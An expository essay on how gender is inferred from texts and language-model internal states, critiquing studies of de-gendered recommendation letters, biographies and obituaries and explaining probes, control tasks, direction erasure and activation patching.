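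A word can also score high when other words in the text carry the same information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment that used a version of SHAP to score the pixels in small images, removed the highest-scoring pixels, and then retrained the classifier. Accuracy did not fall until about 70% of the pixels were gone. Text also repeats information, so if "ballet" is removed from every résumé, a retrained classifier may use "dance" instead.

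The score also doesn't explain why a word and a gender go together. "Eagle" was BigBird's most predictive word for men, and "scout" was fourth, which suggests that many of the men had been Eagle Scouts. But the word "eagle" has nothing to do with being a man, and it might push the classifier towards "male" for a woman who worked in eagle conservation. SHAP is useful for suggesting words to test. Researchers can then show that a word affects the classifier by changing it in otherwise identical texts, but to show that the data contain no substitute for it, they have to remove it everywhere and retrain.

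### A protocol for removal and swap tests

1. Write the list of explicit cues before seeing any results. It should cover possessives, titles, family terms and gendered jobs. The list in *GKnow* (2026) includes "widower", "stepmother" and "headmistress", none of which were on the 29-word list for the résumés. Then read a sample of the edited texts to look for missed names and broken grammar.
2. Decide in advance what size of effect would matter. Young and Matthews set a threshold of 5% for changed answers before they ran any models.
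3. Keep all texts about one person, including edited copies, in the same part of the data. Otherwise, a classifier may recognise someone from training and recall the label. Leininger and colleagues applied this rule to their 30 profiles and repeated the split 30 times, because a single split would have tested only a few of them.
4. Match women and men on occupation as narrowly as the data allow, and on education and experience. Train on an unmatched sample of the same size for comparison.
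5. Test the original classifier on the edited texts, and on copies with the same number of ordinary words removed.
6. Train new classifiers on the edited texts, including both a word-frequency model and a language model, and repeat the training several times. Also train one on randomly shuffled labels, as Qu and colleagues did. If it scores clearly above chance, something is wrong with the test.
7. Swap the subject's pronouns, other people's pronouns and the names, first separately and then together. Run the unedited texts twice to measure random changes.
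8. Report the scores with and without retraining next to each other, along with the score of the pronoun-count rule on each version.

Suppose the original classifier scores 99% on full letters and 52% on letters edited to remove explicit cues, while a new classifier scores 70% on the edited letters. The edited letters still contain information about gender, but there is no sign that the original classifier used it. If the original classifier instead scores 70% on the edited letters too, it had already learned to use that information, even though it rarely needed it.

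## Recommendation letters and obituaries after pronouns are removed

The residency letters that produced the 99.9% score still contained "he", "she", "Mr" and "Ms". When Alexander and colleagues neutralised these words and trained new classifiers, the best accuracy was 63.3%. Always answering "man" would have scored 69.0%, the share of letters about men.

### Letters in which everyone is "she"

The letters supported applications to a large American anaesthesiology programme. Based on the gender applicants reported, 6,205 letters were about men and 2,787 about women. After the names had been masked, the researchers combined two published lists of gendered words and changed each male word to its female counterpart, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". They used female words instead of "they" to keep the sentences grammatical. Changing male words to female ones also avoids having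 to decide whether each "her" should become "his" or "him".

The conversion could still leave clues to the applicant's gender. Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Education Research*, found that, in letters for neurology applicants, professors used gendered words, such as "gentleman" and "wife", about twice as often for men as for women. If anaesthesiologists do the same, a converted letter with many female nouns is more likely to be about a man.

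Alexander and colleagues trained DistilBERT, the similar but larger RoBERTa, and Llama 2, a language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, on the converted letters:

| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Always "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| Men labelled correctly | 74.0% | 70.3% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Women labelled correctly | 40.3% | 39.7% | 44.4% | 0% |
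| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 0.577 | 0.553 | 0.561 | 0.408 |

The last column is not in the paper. It is calculated from the share of letters about men, and the comparisons with it below are also calculated from the paper's published figures.

### Above chance but below the baseline

The paper describes 63% accuracy as "well above chance" and as a sign of "substantial implicit cues". That is higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss, or the 57% (0.69² + 0.31²) expected from randomly guessing "man" 69% of the time to match the share of men in the data. But always answering "man" would be right 69% of the time, which is more accurate than all three models.

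That doesn't mean the models found nothing. DistilBERT answered "woman" for 40% of the women and 26% of the men, so its answers did depend on the applicant's gender. The test set had about 620 letters about men and 279 about women, which gives its balanced accuracy a standard error of

½ × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 620 + 0.403 × 0.597 / 279) ≈ 0.017

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 54% to 61%, which excludes 50%.

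With evidence this weak, a classifier would get the highest accuracy by labeling nearly everyone a man. DistilBERT's "woman" predictions were right 41% of the time, which is better than the 31% expected from random guesses, but "man" would have been right more often. Alexander and colleagues chose the models' settings by macro F1, which rewards identifying some of the women even if overall accuracy falls. A model can therefore detect a real signal and still score below the 69% accuracy of always predicting "man". The balanced accuracy of 57% is better evidence of such a signal.

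The researchers report scores on the converted letters only for retrained models, so the fall from 99.9% doesn't show whether the original DistilBERT had learned any implicit cues.

### Llama 2 after further removal

The researchers next looked for the words that most strongly indicated gender in the converted letters. They used SHAP and, separately, TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are frequent in one group of letters and less typical of the rest. For each method, they took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, masked them, and retrained all three models:

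| | No further words removed | SHAP words removed | TF-IDF words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, accuracy | 63.3% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| DistilBERT, balanced accuracy | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| RoBERTa, accuracy | 61.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| RoBERTa, balanced accuracy | 55% | 57% | 54% |
| Llama 2, accuracy | 61.2% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 2, balanced accuracy | 56% | 50% | 50% |

Llama 2's macro F1 fell from 0.561 to 0.408 with the SHAP words removed and to 0.407 with the TF-IDF words removed. These drops were much larger than the other two models' drops, and the paper treats them as evidence that Llama 2 relied on those words. But removing the SHAP words also raised its accuracy by almost eight points, to exactly the share of men, which is the accuracy a model would get by labeling everyone a man.

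A classifier that always answers "man" has a precision of 0.690 and a recall of 1 for men, and a precision and recall of zero for women. Its F1 for men is 2 × 0.690 / 1.690 = 0.817, and its macro F1 is half of that, 0.408. Its macro precision is 0.345 and its macro recall is 0.500. Llama 2's published scores match all of these to three decimal places. With the TF-IDF words removed, Llama 2's scores fit a model that labeled about four men as women and correctly identified no women.

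Llama 2 had therefore stopped distinguishing between the letters. This can happen when a model trained on unbalanced data learns to predict only the more common label. Llama 2's result is not evidence that the removed words carried the remaining information about gender, because DistilBERT and RoBERTa still scored 56% and 57% in balanced accuracy without the SHAP words. RoBERTa's score rose slightly, but all the changes in balanced accuracy for these two models are small enough to be due to chance.

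The paper's abstract cites "up to 68% classification accuracy" on de-gendered letters as evidence of leakage. No model trained on the converted letters reached that figure, and the paper's summary gives 63%. The closest accuracy is Llama 2's 68.5%, measured after the TF-IDF words were removed. If the abstract's figure comes from there, its main evidence that models can detect gender is from a model that was no longer detecting gender. Either way, 68% is below the majority baseline.

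### Words and topics

The words that distinguish the letters suggest that much of the signal comes from what applicants have done. "Pediatric", "global", "community" and "research" were more typical of letters about women, and "military" and "combat" of letters about men. Some differences in praise contradicted common expectations, with "outstanding" more typical of letters about women, and "calm" and "respectful" of letters about men.

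Alexander and colleagues tested how well subject matter alone predicts gender. They sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and trained a classifier that received only a list of the topics in each letter. It correctly labelled 48% of the women and 63% of the men, a balanced accuracy of about 56%. DistilBERT, which received the full wording, did barely better.

The researchers replaced names with the placeholder "Identifier", which had a higher TF-IDF score in letters for women. Referees may have named female applicants more often, or the masking software may have treated their names differently. Either way, a classifier could use the placeholder as a cue.

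The evidence about single words is also inconsistent. The researchers masked one word at a time and counted how often DistilBERT changed its answer. Masking "leadership" changed the answer from "man" to "woman" about nine times and from "woman" to "man" three times, so they linked the word to men. But their TF-IDF table lists "leadership" among the nouns more typical of women's letters. The results for "research" and "support" conflict in the same way. The counts are small and come only from letters that one model got right and another got wrong, so they are weak evidence about how referees write.

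### Several letters about the same applicant

Residency applicants usually send more than one letter. *Gender Differences in the Language of Lors Written for Anesthesiology Medical Student Applicants* (Woo, Abramowicz and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,132 letters for 316 applicants, or about 3.6 each. Alexander and colleagues split their letters at random and do not mention grouping them by applicant. If an applicant has four letters and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%.

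An applicant's letters might all mention the same naval service or research project, so a classifier could recognise the applicant even with the name masked. This would make no practical difference to a score of 99.9% on letters full of pronouns. But the score on the converted letters is only seven points above 50%, and a small amount of recognition could account for much of that margin. Keeping each applicant's letters together when splitting the data would show whether it does.

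### An earlier study of the same specialty

In *Text Mining for Bias*, Alexander (2022) studied more than 3,000 letters for anaesthesiology applicants. After all explicit gender words were removed, a machine learning model predicted gender "at a rate better than chance". That phrase needs the same care here as in the later paper. Charlotte Alexander is also the first author of the 2026 study, and each set of letters went to a "major" American programme, so the two sets may overlap.

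The 2022 study found small differences in the form of the letters and larger ones in their content. Letters about women more often mentioned acts of service, while letters about men stressed professionalism and technical skills. Some differences remained after controlling for test scores, on which women and men did equally well, and for other characteristics of applicants and referees. In a podcast about the study, Alexander also associated compassion and caring with the letters about women, and achievement and excellence with those about men.

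The 2026 letters only partly match this. "Compassionate" and "care" were again more typical of letters about women, and "professional" of letters about men. But "skill" and "outstanding" were also more typical of letters about women, which fits poorly with the idea that referees reserve praise of technical skill and excellence for men.

### Why word lists can find almost nothing

Most research on gender in recommendation letters uses dictionaries, which are lists of words grouped into categories such as "ability" or "communal". A program counts how often words from each category appear in each letter, and researchers compare the averages for women and men.

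Several of these studies found few differences between letters for men and letters for women. Woo and colleagues compared anaesthesiology letters on 23 measures and found two differences. Letters for men had more tentative words, and letters for women had more words about ability. With 23 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or more differences would appear by chance about a third of the time. Rana and colleagues found no significant gender differences in their main analysis of 431 neurology letters, after correcting for the number of tests. In obstetrics and gynaecology, Healio's *Letters of recommendation for OB/GYN residents do not show gender, racial biases* (2021) reports a similar result.

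Results differ in other specialties and disciplines. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation for computer science* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies of medical specialties. In the study of surgical applicants, men's letters had more words like "outstanding" and women's had more about hard work and kindness. In the radiology study, women's letters had more assertive language than men's.

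A classifier could also beat chance on letters judged unbiased. In *Current Orthopaedic Residency Letters of Recommendation Are Not Biased by Gender*, Lipa, Greene and colleagues (2021) matched 71 women with 111 men by medical school and exam score. The women's letters were longer and more likely to mention ability, leadership and athletics. The researchers concluded that the letters were not biased against women, but a classifier could use these differences to identify the women's letters.

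Dictionaries also leave out most words. *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations for Academic Jobs* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,206 letters. The standard dictionaries showed few gender differences, but they omitted more than 75% of the vocabulary analysed. Among the omitted words, "family" and "children" appeared more often in social science letters about women, and "computational" and "models" in those about men. The researchers excluded such words from their analysis of bias because they mostly described research topics, but a classifier could still use them to predict gender.

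A classifier might also use the referee's gender to guess the applicant's. In the social science letters, men wrote 68% of the letters about men, and women wrote 51% of those about women. Guessing that each applicant has the same gender as their referee would give a balanced accuracy of 60%, higher than DistilBERT achieved on the anaesthesiology letters. The same guess would score only 53% on Rana and colleagues' letters in medicine. A classifier would have to infer the referee's gender from the text, but there could be clues. Bernstein and colleagues found that women wrote longer letters and, in social science, used more communal words. Alexander and colleagues describe masking applicants' names but do not mention masking referees' names, which would make the inference easier if they were left in.

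### Biographies and obituaries

Saran and George, in a student report from the University at Buffalo, describe a similar test on much more revealing texts. They used two sets of biographies and a set of *New York Times* obituaries, and labelled each person by counting pronouns. They removed gender cues in three steps:

1. Replace titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" with "Mx."
2. Replace "he" and "she" with "they", and the other gendered pronouns with matching forms.
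3. Replace the person's name with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "child" for "son" and "daughter".

A classifier that reads the texts after the last step can't copy the pronoun count, provided the replacement worked. They trained a bag-of-words model and BERT, a language model related to DistilBERT, and prompted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without training it. The accuracies after all three steps were:

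| Texts | Always "male" | Bag-of-words | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios (728,321 short biographies) | 83% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| Wikipedia (99,994 longer biographies) | 70% | 92.7% | 87.7% | No score |
| Obituaries (26,661) | 82% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The report gives the share of men in each dataset but doesn't compare the scores with it. It calls all the scores "well above chance", including Llama 2's 82.8% on WikiBios. Always answering "male" would score 83% there if the test texts have the same share of men as the dataset.

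That accuracy is very weak evidence of how well Llama 2 could distinguish between the genders. It corresponds to 172 errors on 1,000 biographies, 830 of which were about men. The model's balanced accuracy was 50% if it misclassified all 170 women and two men, but 90% if all 172 errors were on men. Llama 2 had no training examples from which to learn that most of the subjects were men, so it may well have distinguished between the genders. But it may also have used "male" as a default. In 12% of a sample of its explanations, it took the neutral "they" as a sign of a man. Separate scores for women and men would show which it did.

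The bag-of-words model's 92.7% accuracy on Wikipedia is much stronger evidence. Even if all its errors were on women, it correctly identified 76% of the women and all of the men, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. The same calculation for BERT on the obituaries gives at least 90%. Both are far above the 57% for the recommendation letters, and above the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues' network scored on scrubbed biographies balanced by occupation.

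### An unclear first step

The report gives three conflicting accounts of the texts after the first step. According to its description of the method, this step replaces only titles. According to a later passage, it also removes pronouns, and the discussion of the results calls the same texts "unmodified". This makes the measured effect of removal unclear, because the report measures it by comparing the first step with the third. On the obituaries, for example, the bag-of-words model fell from 93.5% to 89.2% between those steps.

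The scores suggest that the pronouns had already been removed. Since the labels came from counting pronouns, a bag-of-words model with access to them should have scored close to 100% on WikiBios, but it scored 91.1%. One of its strongest cues was "their wife", which would be rare in texts that still contained "his wife". If the pronouns had already been removed, the drop in score on the obituaries measures only the effect of removing names and gendered nouns.

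BERT's score on the obituaries barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.4%. BERT can accept only 512 tokens, so it usually processed only the opening of an obituary. The opening may reveal gender through the person's career, or the software may have left names and gendered words there. Counting the gendered words left in the edited texts would be a simple check.

The report also wrongly states that classifiers trained on the first step did better on fully edited WikiBios texts than classifiers retrained on those texts. In its own figures for the bag-of-words model, the classifier trained on the first step scored 84.4%, only 1.4 points above the majority baseline, while the retrained one scored 86.5%.

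### "Performer", "consort" and "air"

Before gendered nouns were replaced, "actress" was one of the bag-of-words model's strongest cues for women, with a weight of −26.3 (negative weights indicate women). Its replacement, "performer", was a weaker cue, with a weight of −6.5. Since "actor" also became "performer", the new word should indicate women only if a larger share of women's biographies mention acting. Using one word for both hides which one a biography contained, but not the difference in how often women and men have that job.

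"Consort" became a cue for women too, with a weight of −9.7. The report presents it as a substitute for "wife", but is inconsistent about "wife" itself. The text lists "wife" as the strongest cue for men, which makes sense because most people with wives are men. A table lists it as a cue for women with a weight of −11.8, which is the weight the text gives to "husband", so the table probably should say "husband". "Consort" would then be a cue for women because women's biographies mention spouses more often, whatever the spouse's gender.

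Llama 2's explanations point to other cues. Of the 1,200 that Saran and George sorted, the largest group (28%) relied on occupations, and another 21% relied on names the software had missed. One explanation was that "Saldivar" is more common among men, though it is a surname. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. The model may also have recognised some famous people from their achievements, which would reveal their gender without any inference from the language.

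Saran and George also investigated why "air" was a cue for men in the obituaries. They found that it often appeared in military phrases such as "air force", which occurred 1,174 times in men's obituaries and 21 times in women's, a ratio of 56 to 1. Neutral phrases such as "fresh air" and "on the air" had a ratio of 1.6 to 1, which they considered nearly balanced.

These ratios aren't adjusted for the number of obituaries, which was about 4.6 times as high for men. Per obituary, the military phrases were about 12 times as common for men, so the explanation holds. But the neutral phrases were about 2.8 times as common for women. "On the air", which usually refers to broadcasting, appeared almost as many times in women's obituaries as in men's, even though there were far fewer obituaries of women. The same word can therefore indicate either gender depending on the words around it. A model that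 processes words in context can use this information, unlike one that counts single words.

Obituaries and biographies describe whole lives, including wars, marriages and careers once open mainly to men. The recommendation letters describe people with similar training applying for the same kind of job, so they can contain far fewer differences between men and women.

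## Reading gender from a model's internal states

Editing a text can show which words affect a classifier's answers. Researchers with access to a language model's internal states can also look for gender there. An internal state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something such as a person's gender from these states.

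### Training a linear probe

1. Run texts with known gender labels through the model without changing its weights.
2. Take the internal states from one layer and average them over the tokens, so that each text becomes a single list of numbers, h. Some studies use the state of one token instead.
3. On part of the data, find weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for texts about men and negative for texts about women. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.
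4. Compute this score for the remaining texts and report the accuracy or the AUC.

The probe is linear because it only multiplies and adds. The weights w define a direction, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies.

Hai and Li (2026) imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model has gender stereotypes (*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*). She trains a probe on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" and gets an AUC of 1.0. The sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so the probe can succeed if the model represents "he" and "she" differently, as any useful model of English must. "Doctor" appears in both sentences, so it doesn't help the probe tell them apart. To find a stereotype, she would have to test a sentence such as "The doctor is here" and see whether the model's state is closer to its states for sentences about men.

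### The best score a probe can reach

Most real texts are less convenient than these pairs, because many contain no explicit cue. Hai and Li calculate the best AUC a probe can then achieve from two quantities:

- a is the share of texts that carry an explicit cue, which they call a marker.
- s is the separation between the marked texts about men and those about women. It is the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in standard deviations of the texts within each group.

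The AUC is based on random pairs, each with one text about a man and one about a woman. Both texts have a marker with probability a², exactly one does with probability 2a(1 − a), and neither does with probability (1 − a)². Hai and Li assume that scores follow a bell curve and that unmarked texts lie halfway between the two groups and carry no information about gender. This gives

best AUC = a² × Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

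where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last term is halved because the probe can only guess when neither text has a marker. As s grows, both values of Φ approach 1 and the formula becomes

a² + 2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2 = 1 − (1 − a)²/2

If 30% of the texts have a marker, the limit is 1 − 0.7²/2 = 0.755, however strongly the model encodes pronouns.

| Share of texts with a marker | s = 2 | s = 4 | Very large s |
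|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.595 |
| 30% | 0.647 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| 60% | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.920 |
| 100% | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

A simple word search that scores a text +1 for a masculine marker, −1 for a feminine one and 0 for neither would reach the same limit. It ranks every pair correctly unless both texts lack a marker, in which case they tie, so its AUC is also 1 − (1 − a)²/2. A probe that stays below this figure gives no evidence that it detects anything except markers. If unmarked texts contain no information about gender, as the formula assumes, even a more complex probe can't exceed the limit. A probe that reliably exceeds it must therefore be using information in the unmarked texts.

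### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B, all small by current standards. They used sentences such as "The man works as a nurse", which mark gender with nouns rather than pronouns. For neutral sentences, they used "person" or "individual" instead and gave each sentence a random gender label.

When every sentence had a marker, the AUC for gender was 1.000 in all six models. When 30% did, it ranged from 0.671 for BERT to 0.715 for the largest GPT-2, somewhat below the predicted 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small sample of 300 sentences, since the formula describes the best possible probe. They also repeated the test for race, religion and age and for other shares of marked sentences. The predictions' average error was typically 0.015 and at worst 0.048. However, because the labels were random, the neutral sentences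 carried no information about them, so the experiment tests the formula only where its main assumption is true by design.

Models with the same AUC of 1.000 can also differ greatly in their separation s, which for gender was 8.3 in Qwen and 18.7 in the largest GPT-2. When another language model paraphrased the sentences to make them more natural, Qwen's separation fell to 2.8, but its AUC fell only to 0.984.

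### When a null result means too little data

A probe can also fail to find gender because the sample is too small. If a probe's scores have no relation to gender, its AUC on n₁ men and n₂ women varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

For 50 men and 50 women, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.058, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. If 10% of the texts have a marker, detecting markers gives an expected AUC of at most 0.595. The test would therefore miss the signal about half the time, even in a model that separates "he" from "she" perfectly. With 500 men and 500 women, the threshold falls to 0.530 and the same signal is easy to detect.

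Hai and Li therefore recommend calculating the necessary sample size first, and calling a null result from a smaller sample "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". They set their own threshold 40% further from 0.5 because they found that cross-validation, which uses the same texts for training and testing in turn, makes the AUC vary more.

### Control tasks

Hai and Li also ran the test the imagined auditor left out. They applied the probe trained on sentences with words like "man" and "woman" to 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, such as "The person works as a nurse". They labelled each occupation as male- or female-dominated using American labour statistics. The probe distinguished the two groups with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. This is much better evidence of a stereotype than the perfect score, because the sentences contain no gendered words. However,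 the exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only 16 occupations.

A probe trained directly on the neutral sentences scored 1.000 in every model, but the same occupation could appear in both the training and the test sentences, in different wording. The probe might therefore have memorised a label for each occupation without learning anything the female-dominated occupations have in common.

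Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to test whether memorisation could explain a probe's score. The researcher tosses a coin to label each occupation and uses that label in every sentence about it. Nurses and carpenters might be "A" and lawyers "B". The researcher then trains a new probe on these labels. If it also scores 1.000, memorisation is enough to explain the original result. If it scores 60% where the original probe scored 95%, the 35-point difference, known as selectivity, is evidence that the states group the occupations by gender.

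To test whether a classifier has memorised each occupation's label, random labels must be assigned to occupations, not to individual sentences. Hai and Li gave each neutral sentence its own random label and found no score significantly above chance in 72 tests. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but it can't detect memorisation because no occupation had a consistent label to memorise.

A control task can show that a probe's capacity to learn doesn't explain its score, but it can't show which words the information came from. It doesn't help with "he" and "she", because with only two words, its random labels either recreate the original task, perhaps with the labels reversed, or give both words the same label.

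### Encoded information and used information

A probe shows that a model's states encode information about gender, but the model may not use that information in its answers. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) compared the encoding of gender information with its use in RoBERTa models they had trained to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies.

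A probe predicted the gender label correctly for 90.7% of the original biographies and 68.8% of the scrubbed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels came from pronouns, so counting pronouns in the original biographies would have beaten the probe. Some of the cues left after scrubbing were specialties. Among nurses, "midwife" was a cue for women and "emergency" for men.

To reduce bias, the researchers tried scrubbing the training data and two ways of balancing the number of women and men in each occupation. Subsampling removes biographies from the larger group, while oversampling repeats biographies from the smaller one. They then measured two things:

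- Compression measures how much a probe shortens the message needed to transmit the gender labels. A value of 1 means no saving, and higher values mean that gender is easier to read.
- The bias correlation shows whether the model does worse on women, compared with men, in occupations where women are rarer. A value of 0 means no such pattern.

| Training data | Compression | Bias correlation | Bias correlation after retraining the final layer |
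|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Scrubbing made gender much harder to read but barely changed the bias correlation. Subsampling more than halved the correlation, although gender remained about as readable as before. In the subsampled data, gender no longer helps predict occupation, so training doesn't reward the model for using it.

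The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final layer, which predicts an occupation from RoBERTa's internal state. The bias correlation was 0.84 when this layer was trained on the original data and 0.16 when it was trained on the subsampled data. The internal states were identical in both cases, so a probe would have given the same result for both, even though the final layer used the states differently.

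The last column of the table shows the bias after Orgad and colleagues retrained the final layer on the original, unbalanced data. In the subsampled model, most of the bias came back. They call such debiasing superficial and warn against reusing the model for another task. An employer who uses the model without retraining it would still benefit from the lower bias. Across all their models, compression explained less than 5% of the variation in the bias correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. How easily a probe can read gender is therefore a poor guide to a model's current bias and a somewhat better guide to the bias it might show after retraining.

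How easily gender can be read from a model's internal states is also a poor guide to what the model has learned. The researchers found that gender was easier to read from a RoBERTa network with random weights, at a compression of 5.61, than from the one trained on the original data. The random network had learned nothing about women and men, but it still represented "he" and "she" differently.

### Names and writing style

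Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied whether the style of a request affects a model's reply. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style, which linguists associate with women, had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and uses of "we". The other, which linguists associate with men, was more direct. They also told the model to sign off with a common female or male name.

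The direct requests produced job applications that were three to four points harder to read on a readability scale that mostly runs from 0 to 100. The names had no significant effect on any measure of the replies, but a probe could predict the gender of the name from a model's internal states with 71.7% accuracy, and the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy.

Gender seems to be encoded but not used, though the study doesn't show this for either model, because the replies came from GPT-4 and the internal states from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't mean there was none. Emails written for hedged requests averaged 193 words when signed with a woman's name and 210 with a man's.

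The probe's results have simpler explanations too. It could have memorised the names, since there were only ten for each gender, and Van Koevering and Field report no control task to check for this. They also averaged the states over all tokens, which dilutes the signal from a single name but not from a style that affects the whole request. The style probe could succeed by tracking the number of hedges, much as a gender classifier can by counting pronouns, since hedged email requests averaged 9.0 hedges and direct ones 3.3.

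### Erasing a direction

One way to test whether a model uses gender information is to remove it from the internal states. If a probe's weights w have length 1, a researcher can erase its direction by replacing each state h with

h′ = h − (w·h) × w

Suppose the probe's weight vector is w = (0.6, 0.8) and the model's internal state is h = (3, 1). Then w·h = 2.6, and the erased state is h′ = h − (w·h)w = (1.44, −1.08). Ignoring the constant b, the probe's score for h′ is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, the same as for every other erased state. A new probe may find gender along another direction, so some methods repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear classifier might still recover gender after that.

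The researcher then lets the model continue from the erased states and checks whether its answers change. Any damage to the states could change the answers, so the researcher also erases random directions for comparison. If erasing the gender direction changes the answers and erasing random ones does not, the model was using something along the gender direction. If erasing the gender direction has no effect, the model may have ignored gender or used another copy of the information.

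Erasure is less informative about a gender classifier, which must encode gender to output it. It remains unclear where that information came from, and the erased direction may combine several sources. In Hai and Li's tests, the direction that separated "man" from "woman" also partly separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations.

### Factual gender and stereotypes

*GKnow* tests whether these sources can be separated, in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Its factual prompts give a person's gender through a word's meaning, as in "The sister identifies as". Its stereotype prompts only suggest one, as in "The nurse identifies as". The study found the 50 neurons (single units in the network) that contributed most to guessing gender from stereotypes and set their output to zero. Llama's average probabilities for each type of answer were:

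| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotype, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

On the stereotype prompts, the model shifted towards neutral words such as "person", which is the goal of debiasing. But it also chose the wrong gender for 5.5% of the factual prompts, up from none. A bias test with only stereotype prompts would miss these errors.

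The study also looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's performance on a task. In Llama, the circuit for guessing gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's performance when the prompt contained a pronoun instead. The model therefore seems to process "she" and "nurse" partly in the same way, but some of the overlap may arise because the answer to both tasks is "male" or "female". The circuits for these tasks reproduced slightly less of the model's performance on prompts that called for a pronoun as the answer.

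### Copying internal states between runs

Activation patching changes a model's state by copying in a state from another run. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used it on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When they asked for a description of a patient with multiple sclerosis, the model made the patient female 94% of the time, compared with about 76% of real American patients. They then patched it as follows:

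1. Run the model on "The patient is Male" and save part of its state for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. Run it on the request for a patient description.
3. At the same layer, replace that part of the state for the last token of "multiple sclerosis" with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish the description and check the patient's gender.

To choose the layer, they measured how far the patch moved the probability of "Male" towards 1:

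score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If a patch raises the probability from 4% to 52%, the score is 0.48/0.96 = 0.5. The score was highest at layer 18, in the middle of the network. Patching there at normal strength didn't change the patient's gender, but multiplying the copied numbers by two or more made every patient male, and the text remained fluent.

Patching can show that a state causes a change in the output, which a probe can't. But a state at double strength may never occur in normal use, so this result shows only that the model can respond to such a signal. Another test in the same study avoids this problem by using normal strength. Copying the state for "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into a request about colon cancer raised the share of female patients from 8% to 96%.

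They also used patching to study a clinical judgement. They removed the gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, patched in either "Female" or "Male", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for "Female", close to the 3.6-point difference when the prompt stated the gender. The model therefore used gender when it was supplied, but the test doesn't show whether it would have inferred the patient's gender from the edited summary.

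Patching could help test whether a gender classifier counts pronouns. In the short letter about Reyes and his wife, a researcher could replace the model's internal states for the wife's pronouns with those for "he" and "his" from a version about a husband. Swapping the words themselves is easier, but patching one layer at a time could also show where in the network the spouse's pronouns stop affecting the label. Ahsan and colleagues studied generated descriptions and clinical answers, so their results don't show what a gender classifier would do with this letter.

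## What misclassification does to research on gender differences

Many researchers use a gender classifier only to avoid labelling thousands of texts by hand. They want to know whether texts about women differ from texts about men, for example in how often they mention family. Counting pronouns may be good enough for this, but a few wrong labels can distort the comparison, and pronouns can also affect the other things researchers measure.

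### Sorting texts and measuring how gendered they are

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what researchers say it measures. A classifier's accuracy on a set of letters is a valid measure of how well it labels those letters, but it may not measure how gendered the letters are.

Some studies use a classifier to sort texts by gender, then compare the groups on something else, such as length or tone. Others report the classifier's accuracy as a finding, on the reasoning that the easier it is to tell letters about women from letters about men, the more gendered the letters must be.

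Pronouns make letters easy to sort by gender, but they make a classifier's accuracy a bad measure of gendered language. Suppose referees at one university write identical letters for women and men except for "she" and "he", while referees at another avoid pronouns but usually call women "caring" and men "brilliant". A classifier that counts pronouns scores 100% at the first university and does no better than chance at the second. Judged by its accuracy, the first university's letters would wrongly seem more gendered than the second's.

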